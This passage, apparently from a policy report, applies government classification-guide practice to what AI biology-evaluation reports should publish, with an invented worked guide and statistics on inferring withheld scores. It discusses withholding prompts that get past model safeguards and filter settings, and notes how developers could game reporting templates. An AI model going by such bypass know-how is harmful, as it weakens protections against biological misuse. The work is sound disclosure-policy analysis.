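Nuclear secrets age much more slowly. GAO noted that weapon designs from the 1940s and 1950s remain sensitive because the oldest technology is often the simplest to copy. When inspectors examined the department's handling of National Security Information in 2013 and 2014, it had made no original classification decisions since fiscal year 2008. The department's low error rates therefore come from people applying fairly settled rules, and AI evaluators might not do as well with rules that keep changing.

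The five-year limit is a maximum, and the Department of Defense requires an earlier review after any significant change in policy or in the program. For urgent decisions, the department allows memorandums that use the same table format as a guide, and each decision must go into a guide within a year. The Energy Department issues short bulletins for the same purpose and adds them to the relevant guide at the next revision.

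Suppose testers find that a new model can plan a virus-growing step that earlier models always got wrong. The official in charge could sign a one-row memorandum that afternoon without reopening the rest of the guide. The memorandum might let testers report that the model passed the test but protect the plan it produced.

Tying a guide entry's end date to an event helps keep the entry from outlasting its usefulness, though someone has to watch for the event. For example, an evaluator could withhold a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards until the developer has fixed the weakness, or withhold a method until someone else publishes it.

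These rules seem to answer most of the objection, but they don't help if nobody notices that a new decision is needed, or if the official takes too long to make it. An Energy Department classifier with new nuclear information that no guide covers may wait up to 90 days for an answer. An AI developer that wants to publish a system card on the day it releases a model would need an answer within a few days.

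### How often to review, and what it would cost

A full review every six months would roughly match the pace of Anthropic's releases. The evaluator should also check the affected entries whenever a major new model arrives, and add interim decisions to the guide at the next review instead of having a year to do so. Some entries could go longer without review, such as whether to publish the date of a test or the questions in a staff survey, because they don't depend much on how capable the newest model is.

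Reviewing the whole guide more often than that could do harm. People make mistakes when rules change, like the two classifiers who missed the new code in 2011. At Los Alamos, links in the classifiers' handbook still led to an old website after the classification office moved its official list. If an evaluator reissued a guide every month, some reviewers would probably work from the wrong edition.

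None of the audits recorded how many hours it takes to maintain a guide, but we can make a rough estimate. Suppose a guide has 40 entries, and a subject specialist, a security specialist and the approving official each spend an hour on every entry. One review takes 120 hours, or three working weeks, so two reviews a year take six weeks. Ten urgent decisions, each occupying two people for a day, add four weeks. If it takes another two weeks to tell reviewers about the changes and test them, the total is 12 weeks a year, or about a quarter of a full-time job.

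These hours are guesses. If the real figure is four times higher, the guide would need one full-time person. A large AI developer could easily afford that, but a small testing group might not be able to. Companies sharing a guide would also need extra time to agree on its entries. The Energy Department's headquarters has a training staff of seven, but they teach and test hundreds of people across dozens of guides.

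Making sure that the reviews happen at all may be harder. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General found that between October 2015 and July 2016 the department's intelligence office had completed only a third of its required annual reviews of classification decisions. A senior official blamed a lack of resources. At Los Alamos, evaluators reported in 2017 that the classification office had too few staff, and the shortage remained in 2019. An AI evaluator could guard against missed reviews by requiring a named person to confirm that the relevant entries are current before it publishes each system card.

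## Existing disclosure rules for AI evaluations, tested as guides

AI developers already have something close to a classification guide for biology tests. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, sorts 18 kinds of information by who should see them. It partly overlaps with STREAM, a checklist of what a developer's report on chemical and biological tests should contain, and with a post from Canada's AI Safety Institute on what evaluators should share. The three documents agree on a good deal, but not on how much to publish about elicitation, which is probably the question evaluators most need answered.

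### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, worked out the tiers in discussions with experts and published them on March 18, 2025.

| Tier | Who may see the information | Kinds of information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question; branch of science; high-level evaluation methods; methods used on public benchmarks; scores on public benchmarks; who took part; which models the testers used*; sample tasks*; how the testers analyzed the results*; main findings in general terms*; limits of the study |
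| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, trusted researchers and other developers | Fully specified threat models*; in-depth evaluation methods; detailed analysis and interpretation of results*; high-level model enhancements* |
| 3 | People responsible for guarding against the model's risks, such as its developer and sometimes a government agency | Specific model vulnerabilities*; training data; private datasets |

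The asterisks mark eight items whose tier may change with the test results. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and a threat model describes who might attack, how, and with what help from AI. "Model enhancements" is the Forum's name for elicitation techniques such as fine-tuning (extra training) and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools or work in several steps).

The Frontier Model Forum called the tiers preliminary and said they would need regular updates, but it doesn't seem to have made any. Its *Publications* page, where the newest entry is dated July 31, 2026, lists only the original version. It also lists no equivalent for tests of cyberattack abilities.

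### How the tiers perform as a guide

The tiers do some things well. They make 11 of the 18 items public, so a cautious author can see what is safe to include. For some sensitive items, the Frontier Model Forum also suggests something to publish instead, much like the "Unclassified" note in a defense guide. For example, an author can print a sample question with the virus's name removed, or give the number of hours spent on elicitation without describing the techniques.

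Most of the items are too broad, though. "High-level evaluation methods" are public, while "in-depth evaluation methods" are for trusted networks only. An author can't tell from the tiers whether it would be high-level or in-depth to write that a test had 48 questions on laboratory troubleshooting, checked by two microbiologists. The Forum says that the type of study and its general content are high-level, but it doesn't say how much detail would make a description in-depth.

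The tiers also often fail to give one answer per item. Defense guides are not allowed to give a level as a range, but the eight items marked with asterisks come close to that because their tier depends on the results. Footnotes make two more items depend on the results by letting evaluators withhold the specific branch of biology or details of the participants if the results are worrying. That leaves at most eight of the 18 items with a fixed tier. The Forum describes its recommendations as "general rather than absolute", which is honest but leaves a reviewer with a lot to decide.

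The Forum gives a reason for each item, but the reason is often the benefit of sharing. It usually describes the harm only as "information or attention hazards" (an attention hazard is the risk of alerting people to a possible misuse), and rarely explains who could misuse the detail or how. For training data, it lists misuse risks, commercial concerns and attention hazards in one sentence, without the separate labels Anthropic used in 2026.

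Only one of the 18 items has a time limit. Evaluators may share a specific vulnerability more widely once the developer has patched it, or after a preset period such as 12 months. This is close to what the Department of Defense requires, an event plus a latest date. But elsewhere the Forum says that evaluators shouldn't publish findings that point to an exploitable vulnerability until someone fixes it, so the two passages conflict if the vulnerability is still unpatched when the period ends. That could easily happen with a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't patch copies that other people already have.

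No named official is responsible for the tiers, so an author who doesn't understand an entry has nobody to ask. The Frontier Model Forum welcomes discussion, but there is no procedure for challenging an entry, and an outside researcher who thinks a developer has withheld too much cannot appeal.

The lack of an owner matters more because the tiers let evaluators share information more widely only if they have high confidence that doing so won't create a hazard. US officials, by contrast, must leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it. The Forum's caution is defensible for biology, since nobody can take back a published protocol. But vague entries create a lot of doubt, and under the Forum's rule all of it counts against publication.

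### When the right answer depends on the result

Whether some items can be published will inevitably depend on the evaluation's results. For example, testers might write software that lets a model search scientific papers and correct its own laboratory protocols. If the model then produces a working protocol, a description of the software gives an attacker a large part of the instructions, but if the model fails, the same description gives only a method that didn't work. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests that when a model crosses a capability threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only general findings, such as the overall risk level.

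A claim that a model cannot do something may call for more openness than usual. The Forum reports that some experts hold this view for every category of information. One of the two reasons it gives is that the evaluator has already checked that the dangerous ability is absent, so publishing is less risky. This assumes that the claim is correct. If the testers missed the ability, they will have published a threat model that the AI can carry out. Even if they were right, a more capable AI may arrive within months, when the threat model will still be online.

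The second reason, that outsiders need the details to check the claim, seems much stronger. A single success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure may only mean that the testers used a poor prompt or a test that is easy to misread.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a case in which the question format affected whether a new model looked better than an older one. OpenAI tested o3 on questions about fixing problems in virology experiments, using a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59 percent, so o3 appeared to be no better. SecureBio, the nonprofit that developed the test, later used a harder version in which the model has to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent while o1 scored 35. OpenAI had stated which version it used, and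 SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method, so this wasn't concealment. But a reader who didn't know the format would have had no reason to suspect that the test was too easy to show a difference. Publishing the format seems unlikely to help an attacker.

#### How a gap can reveal the result

If evaluators publish a detail after reassuring results and withhold it after alarming ones, readers can learn the result from the gap. Suppose a developer tests 200 models, of which 20 cross a threshold. It withholds a certain detail for all 20, and also for nine of the other 180 for commercial reasons. A reader who sees the gap knows that the model is one of 29, and that 20 of those crossed the threshold, so the chance is about 69 percent. Before noticing the gap, the reader would have said 10 percent. (The numbers are invented, but the effect is large whenever evaluators rarely withhold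 the detail for other reasons.)

Under the defense rule against ranges, evaluators would write a separate entry for each outcome, such as "scaffolding used in a test the model failed: public" and "scaffolding used in a test the model passed: trusted networks only". An author with a draft and a result could then look up how widely each detail can be shared. Readers could still guess the result from an omission, and a public guide would make this easier by showing which outcome leads to that omission.

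Whether the guess does harm depends on what the evaluator wants to protect. If the report already states that the model crossed the threshold, leaving out the scaffolding reveals nothing new, and separate entries work well. If the outcome itself is secret, the evaluator needs one rule that applies whatever the result. For example, a tester who names five pathogens in one report and only four in the next has probably shown readers which one matters, and never naming pathogens avoids this. The Energy Department's "no comment" policy works for the same reason, because it covers false reports as well as true ones.

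A single rule withholds the detail from readers even when it would have been harmless. Evaluators should probably use such a rule only for a few items, such as the pathogen or the particular safeguard that failed, and publish the overall outcome in nearly every case.

The Frontier Model Forum mostly leaves disclosure to evaluators' judgment, and its main example shows how this can go wrong. It says that evaluators shouldn't name the model they tested if the results show an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. Earlier in the same document, it says they should name a model that is already public, even if this adds to the hazard, because outside security experts can then help. The document therefore gives conflicting advice to an evaluator who finds such a weakness in a public model. The example also doesn't suit system cards, which name the model in the title.

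Separate entries also need a clear line between the outcomes. If a developer decides after the test what counts as crossing a threshold, it can choose the result and therefore which disclosure rule applies. Developers would have to set the line beforehand, which STREAM covers.

### What STREAM requires and what it lets developers withhold

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, approached the problem from the other side and listed what a report must contain. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and settled on 28 criteria in six groups:

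- what threat the test is relevant to
- how the testers built and graded it
- how they elicited the model's abilities
- how the model performed
- how people or other models performed, for comparison
- how the developer interpreted the results.

Each criterion has a minimum, worth half a point, and a fuller version, worth a whole point. To get half a point for elicitation, a developer has to describe briefly how testers prompted the model, how they generated and selected its answers, and which tools and scaffolding they used. For the whole point, it must also give details such as the time or token limits, how testers designed the prompts, and the data they used for any fine-tuning. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model processes.)

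STREAM is much more specific than the Forum's tiers. It also sets out what a report has to include, which a classification guide leaves open. But STREAM isn't a classification guide either, because it doesn't list dangerous details one by one or set a date when their protection ends. It covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, so it wouldn't have applied to the employee survey that Anthropic left out of its 2026 risk report.

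Developers can withhold sensitive details under STREAM without losing points, but the conditions vary:

- A developer may redact most of a sample question if readers can still see how complex the task is.
- It may omit methods of defeating a model's safeguards if it has shared them with at least one outside party, such as a government institute.
- If only sensitive details would show that the elicitation was thorough, an outside party must attest in the report that it was.

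McCaslin and colleagues also allow this kind of attestation for anything else a developer reasonably believes shouldn't be public. Their sample redacted question omits the pathogen and the genetic changes, but readers can still learn which four things the model had to provide, that one cut covers four protocol steps of about 600 words, and that the question is slightly harder than average for the test.

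#### How three developers' reports compared

Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were at least partially met by one or more reports, and no report met the other seven. None of the reports included a sample benchmark question or full details of elicitation, or stated concretely what results would have changed its conclusions. These were among the more detailed reports of the time. The sample is small and old, and the researchers acknowledge that reasonable people could grade some items differently.

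The companies couldn't have followed STREAM, which didn't exist when they wrote these reports. But in March, weeks before the first of the three reports came out, the Frontier Model Forum had recommended including a redacted sample question. All three companies belong to the Forum, and none included one. They may have worried about security or about other developers training on the question, or they may not have thought of it. Whatever the reason, nobody had the job of checking drafts against the tiers.

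Some of the missing information was not sensitive. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published human scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the humans had taken a harder version of one test. These scores considerably change how a reader would see the model's results. A guide that marked human comparison scores as public would have removed any security excuse for omitting them, but getting a developer to include them takes something like STREAM.

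### The evaluation network's advice

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including Canada, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. It published its first best-practice document in 2026, along with posts by individual members. The Canadian institute wrote the post on disclosure, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's account of the network's meeting in Seoul.

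In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department, the institute recommends maximum transparency by default. Evaluators should at least state the purpose of the test, the method, the model and settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. Like the Forum, the institute distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted parties such as governments, and the model's developer. It names three things to consider withholding:

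- datasets with dangerous contents
- lessons from trying to defeat a model's safeguards
- test questions that developers might train on.

The last item protects the test rather than the public. A model that has seen the questions in training may score well without having the ability being tested, which makes the test useless. This reason for withholding questions applies equally to harmless ones, so an AI guide would need a separate heading for it. ISED recommends withholding a large share of the questions but says evaluators still disagree about how large. Publishing one sample question, as both the Forum and STREAM recommend, would do little damage.

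ISED also advises evaluators to analyze what someone could infer from the information they share about attacks on safeguards. This resembles the government rules on combinations of harmless facts, and the Forum's tiers have no similar entry. Otherwise, the post is a less useful guide than the tiers. Its rule is to withhold every feature of a test that could help someone misuse a model. That aim is sensible, but it wouldn't help a reviewer judge a particular sentence. The post also sets no end dates, names no owner and gives no way to challenge a decision. These gaps aren't really faults, since the institute set out to write principles.

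### The conflict over elicitation

Readers need to know how hard testers tried to bring out a model's abilities, but attackers would like to know which techniques worked. The Frontier Model Forum says many of its experts wanted developers to publish their elicitation techniques, but there wasn't enough agreement to put them in the public tier. STREAM makes the same information public by default.

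The disagreement is clearer for particular details:

| Detail | Frontier Model Forum | STREAM | ISED's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on elicitation | May be public | Public for attempts to defeat safeguards | Not addressed |
| Settings such as temperature (how random the answers are) | No separate entry | Public for full credit | Public |
| Design of the scaffolding | Trusted networks | Public, unless sensitive and attested | Public, unless it could help with misuse |
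| Data used for fine-tuning | Private | Described publicly for full credit, unless sensitive and attested | Not addressed |
| A prompt that defeats a safeguard | Private until fixed, or for a preset period | May stay private if an outside party has seen it | Private, but shared with the developer or other trusted parties |

The documents conflict little in the first and last rows and differ most on fine-tuning data. The Forum puts the specific data used to improve a model's score on a biology test in its most restricted tier, while a developer that wants full credit under STREAM has to describe that data. A general description, such as "about 2,000 published virology protocols", might satisfy both. Readers would learn that the testers made a serious effort, but not which protocols to collect.

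"Elicitation" therefore seems too broad to be a single entry, and much of the argument may come from treating it as one. Scaffolding would still be difficult to classify, because a common design that anyone can download needs no protection, but a new one that lets a model complete a dangerous task for the first time probably does.

The network's own documents also seem to conflict. NAAIMES's best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends that evaluators document every change they make during elicitation, the settings they tried and discarded, and any attempts to bypass safeguards, with the methods and their effects. ISED tells evaluators not to publish such details if they could help an attacker. The two are compatible if "document" means keeping a full private record and publishing part of it. But NAAIMES says the records should let others judge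 whether a test was fair, and it doesn't specify who those others are.

#### What an outside attestation can do

STREAM lets an independent party see what the public can't and attest to it. The attestation is more useful if the outside party describes what it checked. "We tried three further methods for 40 hours and the score didn't rise" gives readers more evidence than "We reviewed the elicitation and found it adequate." STREAM requires the attestation to concern the specific information withheld, which should at least rule out a blanket endorsement.

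The outside party also needs some freedom to write what it thinks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper, recommends that developers have only narrowly defined rights to redact an evaluator's report. It also recommends that the evaluator keep editorial control and state whether any redactions affect its conclusions, much as METR does. The paper contrasts this with an arrangement under which OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the work's scope and terms.

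Details shared with an outside party could leak. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that full test transcripts might reveal facts about pathogens, scaffolding methods or weaknesses in safeguards. It suggests redacting sensitive information that isn't central to the results, sending the riskiest reports only to evaluators with strong security, or using nondisclosure agreements. Redaction needs care, because an evaluator can't vouch for elicitation it hasn't seen.

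### Whether rigid formats invite gaming

ISED warns that overly rigid reporting could encourage gaming or limit innovation. It expects evaluators to use report templates more often and links to one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but it wants templates to stay flexible. The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which described its own draft practices for benchmark tests as preliminary in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

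The worry about gaming is reasonable, because a developer could fill in every box of a template with statements that are true but useless. For example, a developer could write only "we used custom fine-tuning" in a box labelled "elicitation".

McCaslin and colleagues considered this problem and argue that vague questions are easy to game. They dropped items that wouldn't clearly inform a reader and made others more concrete. For example, they ask about the question writers' experience and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than whether a report describes how the test was developed. A developer can still lie, but it can't answer these questions with a generality. Five people also used a late draft to score two reports, and their feedback led to clearer wording, although the paper gives no figure for how often they agreed.

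This seems right, though incomplete, and it also applies to classification guides. A precise entry makes it harder to hide an embarrassing result under a protected heading. The Forum's tiers give looser advice, telling evaluators to "take caution" when reporting findings, which could justify withholding almost anything.

Specific questions don't prevent every kind of gaming, though. STREAM grades only how well a test is reported, so a developer could get full marks for perfectly describing an easy test. A developer could also leave out a test with worrying results, since STREAM grades only the tests that appear in the report. Some criteria apply only in certain circumstances, and McCaslin and colleagues concede that outsiders often won't be able to tell when a developer has ignored one that applies.

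The worry about innovation is easier to address. STREAM has numbered versions that are expected to be revised, and it lets developers change its three-page template. It also leaves some kinds of test out of its scoring. It offers only preliminary advice on studies that measure how much a model helps people with a biology task, because a laboratory study of novices raises issues that a set of exam questions doesn't, such as how long participants had to learn and which harmless organism replaced the dangerous one.

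## A worked guide for one AI biology evaluation

This illustrative guide uses an invented test, model and results, and names no real organism or laboratory method. The test has 200 questions about fixing failed experiments, with 50 in each of four areas, A to D.

Before running the test, the evaluator marked Area D as sensitive because it covers the work a novice would find hardest. The evaluator will withhold the Area D score whatever it is, so readers can't infer from the omission whether the model did well.

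The guide has three audiences, which roughly follow the Frontier Model Forum's tiers. "Public" means everyone. "Trusted" means government agencies and outside reviewers whom the evaluator has named in advance. "Developer" means the testers and the company staff who can fix the model.

### The draft entries

| No. | Element of information | Who may see it | Reason | End date or event | What the report may state publicly |
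|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overall score, its interval, and the cut-off chosen before the test | Public | Readers need it to judge the risk | None | The exact figures |
| 2 | Scores for Areas A, B and C | Public | Readers can see where the model is weak | None | The exact figures |
| 3 | Score for Area D | Trusted | Misuse: a high score would tell attackers which hard task to give the model | When someone publishes a comparable score for a public model, or after 12 months | "An outside reviewer saw this score, and the risk level takes it into account" |
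| 4 | Human baseline: number of people, qualifications, average and range | Public | The model's score means little without it | None | The exact figures, without names |
| 5 | Text of the questions and answers | Trusted | Test integrity; also misuse, for questions with hazardous details | When the evaluator retires the test, except for the hazardous questions | One typical question, without the organism, quantities or answer |
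| 6 | The agent and the sequence of steps in the threat model | Trusted | Misuse: together they amount to a plan | No event; the evaluator must renew or end the protection every 12 months | The attacker's training and resources, and the kind of help they would want |
| 7 | Elicitation effort: hours, testers, runs and time limits | Public | Readers can judge how hard the testers tried | None | The exact figures |
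| 8 | Elicitation method: prompts, training data and software design | Trusted | Misuse: it would save an attacker the search | When someone else publishes an equivalent method, or after 12 months | The general kind of method, such as "a search tool" |
| 9 | A way past one of the model's safeguards | Developer | Misuse: it works for anyone who copies it | When an outside tester confirms the fix; if there is no fix after 12 months, the evaluator decides again | Before the fix: "The testers sent their findings on safeguards to the developer". Afterward: how many weaknesses they found |
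| 10 | Which kinds of safeguard were on during the test | Public | A low score may only mean that the model refused to answer | None | The full list |
| 11 | Settings of a safeguard, such as the words that trigger a filter | Developer | Misuse: they show how to avoid it | When the developer replaces the safeguard | The kind of safeguard, such as "an output filter" |

The "reason" column is a short version of the "Value" and "Damage" notes in a defense guide, and the last column serves the same purpose as the "Unclassified" note. For a public entry, the reason is what readers gain. Anyone who later wants to withhold the human baseline, for example, will have to explain why that gain no longer matters.

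Entry 5 gives two reasons because they stop applying at different times. Once the evaluator retires the test, it no longer matters whether a developer trains on the questions, but a question with hazardous details remains just as hazardous.

Entry 9 is stricter than the Frontier Model Forum's tiers because its protection doesn't lapse after 12 months if the weakness is still open; the evaluator has to make a new decision at that point. The Forum shares even the fact that some unnamed model can be exploited only within trusted networks. A system card names its model, so before a fix the testers use the same sentence whether they found ten weaknesses or none.

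A real developer would probably want entries for trade secrets too, with a separate reason label.

### Applying the guide to a report

Suppose the testers write a short report with nine passages. A reviewer looks up each one in the guide and either keeps it or replaces it with wording the guide allows.

| Passage in the draft | Entry | Published wording |
|---|---|---|
| Names an agent and lists the steps a small group would have to complete | 6 | "The test concerns whether the model could help a few people with undergraduate science training and little money to correct failed laboratory work." |
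| Gives the overall score and the cut-off | 1 | No change: "In one run, the model answered 140 of 200 questions correctly (70%, 95% interval 64% to 76%). The testers had decided beforehand that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that it lacked the ability." |
| Gives the specialists' results | 4 | No change: "Twelve specialists with relevant doctorates averaged 61% on the same questions. Their scores ranged from 50% to 72%." |
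| Prints one question in full, with its answer | 5 | "A question of average difficulty describes a failed experiment with [organism withheld] and asks which of five changes would correct it." |
| States how long the testers worked | 7 | No change: "Three testers spent 240 hours on elicitation." |
| Quotes the most successful prompt and explains how a checking program works | 8 | "The testers wrote their own prompts and gave the model a literature search tool and a program for checking its answers." |
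| States which safeguards were on | 10 | No change: "The score comes from a version with no refusal training and no output filter." |
| Describes a phrasing that got past the released version's refusals | 9 | "The testers sent their findings on safeguards to the developer." |
| Lists the four area scores | 2 and 3 | "Area A: 30 of 50. Area B: 34 of 50. Area C: 33 of 50. Area D: withheld. An outside reviewer saw this score, and the risk level takes it into account." |

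Four passages go out unchanged and four go out in less detail. Only the last one loses a figure outright.

A reader can still check the 95 percent interval using the score and the number of questions. The standard error is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 200, or about 3.2 percentage points, and 1.96 times that is about 6.4 points on either side of 70 percent. The bottom of the interval, about 63.6 percent, is above the 60 percent cut-off, so the test doesn't rule out the ability. The reader can also see that the model beat the average specialist by nine points but at least one specialist beat the model.

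The interval covers only the uncertainty that comes from which questions the testers happened to ask. It doesn't account for whether better prompts would have raised the score, so the model's real ability could be above 76 percent. It also doesn't show how much the score would vary if the testers ran the test again, but the report discloses that they ran it only once, so a careful reader can allow for that.

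The reader has to take other things on trust, such as whether the answer key is right and whether the 240 hours were well spent. The testers could help by reporting who wrote the key and whether anyone checked it independently, which McCaslin and colleagues ask for under STREAM. No entry in the guide restricts either detail.

### How the report gives away the hidden score

Readers can calculate the withheld Area D score from the last row of the table. The overall score is 140 and the three published area scores add up to 97, so the model got 43 of the 50 Area D questions right, or 86 percent. An attacker who does this subtraction learns that the model is much better at the hardest part of the work than at anything else on the test.

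The reviewer made no mistake. Entries 1, 2 and 3 are each sensible for the figure they cover, but the guide has no instruction to consider the figures together.

Rounding the overall score does little to hide the Area D score. To the nearest five points, the overall score is still 70 percent, so a reader can work out that the model got somewhere between 135 and 145 questions right. Subtracting 97 leaves 38 to 48 for Area D, or about 76 to 96 percent. Even the bottom of that range is above the model's score in every other area. If the testers also round the other three area scores, the range widens to about 70 to 100 percent, and Area D still looks like the model's best area.

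Hiding a second area score works better. If the testers also withhold Area A's score of 30, the reader can work out that the two hidden scores add up to 73 out of 100. Each score can be at most 50, so each must be at least 23, and the Area D score could be anything from 46 to 100 percent. The reader still learns that the model got at least 37 right in one of the two areas, but not which one.

### How statisticians protect their tables

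Government statisticians have dealt with this problem for decades, because they publish totals for industries and schools while keeping individual companies and pupils confidential. *Magnitude tabular data*, a handbook chapter on protecting such tables, gives the example of a sector with three parts that produces 56,600 million euros' worth of goods. If statisticians hide one part but publish the total and the other two parts, 47,600 and 8,002, anyone can calculate that the hidden part is 998. They can prevent this by also hiding a second figure that isn't sensitive in itself, which is called secondary or complementary suppression. A hidden figure's feasibility interval is the range that a reader can still work out for it, such as 46 to 100 percent for Area D.

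This mistake is easy to make, even for people whose job is to avoid it. The National Center for Education Statistics' *Statistical Methods for Protecting Personally Identifiable Information in Aggregate Reporting* (2010) examined how US states published school test results. States hid the results of very small groups of pupils, but 38 of them published enough about the other groups and the whole year group for a reader to work out the hidden results.

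Replacing exact numbers with ranges didn't always hide them. In one of the center's examples, a school reports that it tested 40 to 49 pupils and gives the percentage at each level of achievement to two decimal places. Only one number in that range, 41, makes every percentage correspond to a whole number of pupils. The same method shows that 34 of the pupils had no individualized education plan (a plan for a child with a disability). That leaves seven who did, and subtraction shows that all seven scored below the "proficient" level. An AI evaluator who gives a rough number of questions alongside a precise percentage risks revealing exact counts in the same way.

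#### Other reports and insiders

Hiding a second figure doesn't help if somebody else publishes it. The National Center for Education Statistics describes a district with two schools, one of which hides the results of several groups of pupils. The other school and the district publish theirs in full, so a reader can recover every missing figure by subtracting the other school's results from the district's. In the AI case, the developer might publish in a blog post the 30 for Area A that the testers removed from their report.

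Some readers also have private knowledge. The handbook chapter gives the example of a published total of 100,000 to which one company contributed 50,000 and another 49,000. The second company can subtract its own figure and conclude that its rival contributed at most 51,000, which is only 2 percent too high. Similarly, an outside group that graded the Area A questions would know the 30 and could use it to calculate the 43.

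To prevent this, statistical agencies set a minimum error for a rival company's best estimate. According to the chapter, they must keep this margin secret, probably because a reader who knew it could narrow the range further. For example, if the evaluator promised that the true Area D score was at least ten points inside both ends of the published range, the reader could narrow the range from 46 to 100 percent to between 56 and 90 percent. A rule about the total width of the range is safer to publish, because the reader can calculate the width anyway.

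#### The missing entry

Instead of hiding a figure, statistical agencies can publish its feasibility interval, though the chapter reports a perception that most users prefer actual figures. They can also change the numbers slightly so that the table still adds up but the sensitive figure is wrong. That might be acceptable in a table of farm output, but it would be a bad idea in a safety report, where readers need to know that every published score is real.

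The best choice here is to merge two rows of the table and publish one score for Areas A and D together. A reader who has the overall score could work out that joint figure in any case, so printing it gives nothing away and saves readers the arithmetic. The guide therefore needs a twelfth entry:

| No. | Element of information | Who may see it | Reason | End date or event | What the report may state publicly |
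|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Any set of figures, including those in other public accounts of the test, that places the Area D score in a range less than 40 points wide | Trusted | Misuse: the same as entry 3 | When entry 3 ends | A joint score for Areas A and D |

The evaluator also has to remove Area A from entry 2, or the two entries would contradict each other. The last passage of the report now reads: "Area B: 34 of 50. Area C: 33 of 50. Areas A and D together: 73 of 100." The evaluator keeps the sentence about the outside reviewer.

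The evaluator must choose Area A as the partner before seeing the results. If the evaluator instead merged Area D with whichever area scored lowest, to get the widest range, readers who knew that rule could infer that Area A scored no more than 33, the lower of the two published scores. They could then work out that Area D scored at least 40 out of 50, or 80 percent, and most of the protection would be lost.

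The Department of Defense likewise wants guidance on combinations of harmless facts to specify exactly what is classified, at what level and for how long. If an entry only warned reviewers to "consider whether figures could be combined", they would have to discover the subtraction themselves. With entry 12, the reviewer works out the lowest and highest possible scores for Area D and checks whether they are at least 40 points apart.

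This protection also withholds the Area A score, which was harmless, and keeps readers from seeing that the model did far better than its average in the area that matters most. They have to rely on the outside reviewer's statement that the risk level reflects that result. If the evaluator can't explain how knowing the 86 percent score would help an attacker, it should publish all four scores and drop entries 3 and 12.

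### Trying out the guide on two reviewers

A guide should lead different reviewers to the same answer, and an evaluator can test this with little effort before using it. The evaluator collects 40 passages from old drafts, some of them harmless, and gives them to two reviewers who know the subject but didn't write the guide. Each works alone, marks every passage "withhold" or "release", and notes which entry in the guide they relied on.

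Researchers use a similar procedure to select studies for literature reviews. In the version that *Systematic Literature Reviews in Software Engineering* (2020) describes, two people first go through five studies together, explaining their reasons out loud. They then judge the same 20 studies, calculate how often they agree and discuss the differences. The initial joint discussion would also suit a classification guide, because it shows how people read an entry as well as what they decide.

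Suppose the trial comes out like this:

| | Second reviewer withholds | Second reviewer releases |
|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer withholds** | 10 | 4 |
| **First reviewer releases** | 4 | 22 |

The reviewers agree on 32 of the 40 passages, or 80 percent, but some of that agreement would have happened by chance. According to McHugh's article on measuring agreement, the statistician Jacob Cohen pointed out in the 1960s that people who don't know the answer will still sometimes agree by guessing. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this.

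Chance agreement depends on how often each reviewer withholds a passage. Here each withholds 14 of 40 passages, or 35 percent, and releases the other 65 percent. If they had made these decisions at random at these rates, they would both have withheld a passage 12.25 percent of the time (0.35 × 0.35) and both released it 42.25 percent of the time (0.65 × 0.65), for a total of 54.5 percent agreement by chance.

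Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.545) ÷ (1 − 0.545) = 0.255 ÷ 0.455 ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The reviewers' agreement was therefore a little over halfway between chance and perfect.

#### How good is 0.56?

There is no accepted pass mark for agreement between reviewers. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, a medical study of how people classify blood-flow readings, used two common scales side by side. A score of 0.56 is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale but "weak" on McHugh's stricter one. The stricter label seems closer to the truth for a guide meant to keep dangerous biology from being released, because each reviewer would have released four passages that the other wanted to withhold.

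Forty passages are also too few to estimate kappa precisely. By a standard approximation, the 95 percent interval around 0.56 runs from about 0.29 to 0.83, so a second trial of the same guide could easily produce a much higher or lower value. *Dementia service readiness in Pakistan*, which had only 36 ratings to compare, didn't calculate kappa because the result would have been more likely to mislead than inform. An evaluator could still use kappa as a rough warning, but a rise from 0.56 to 0.65 wouldn't prove that a new draft is better. Halving the width of the interval would take about 160 passages.

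When one answer is rare, kappa can also be low even though the reviewers usually agree. Suppose nearly all 40 passages are harmless. Both reviewers release 36 of them, and each withholds two that the other releases. They agree 90 percent of the time, yet kappa is slightly below zero. Here the low kappa reflects a real problem, since the reviewers never agreed on a passage to withhold. In other cases it may only reflect a lopsided sample, so *Systematic Literature Reviews in Software Engineering* recommends reporting the plain percentage alongside kappa. The evaluator should also include plenty of passages in the sample that somebody might want to withhold.

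#### What the disagreements show

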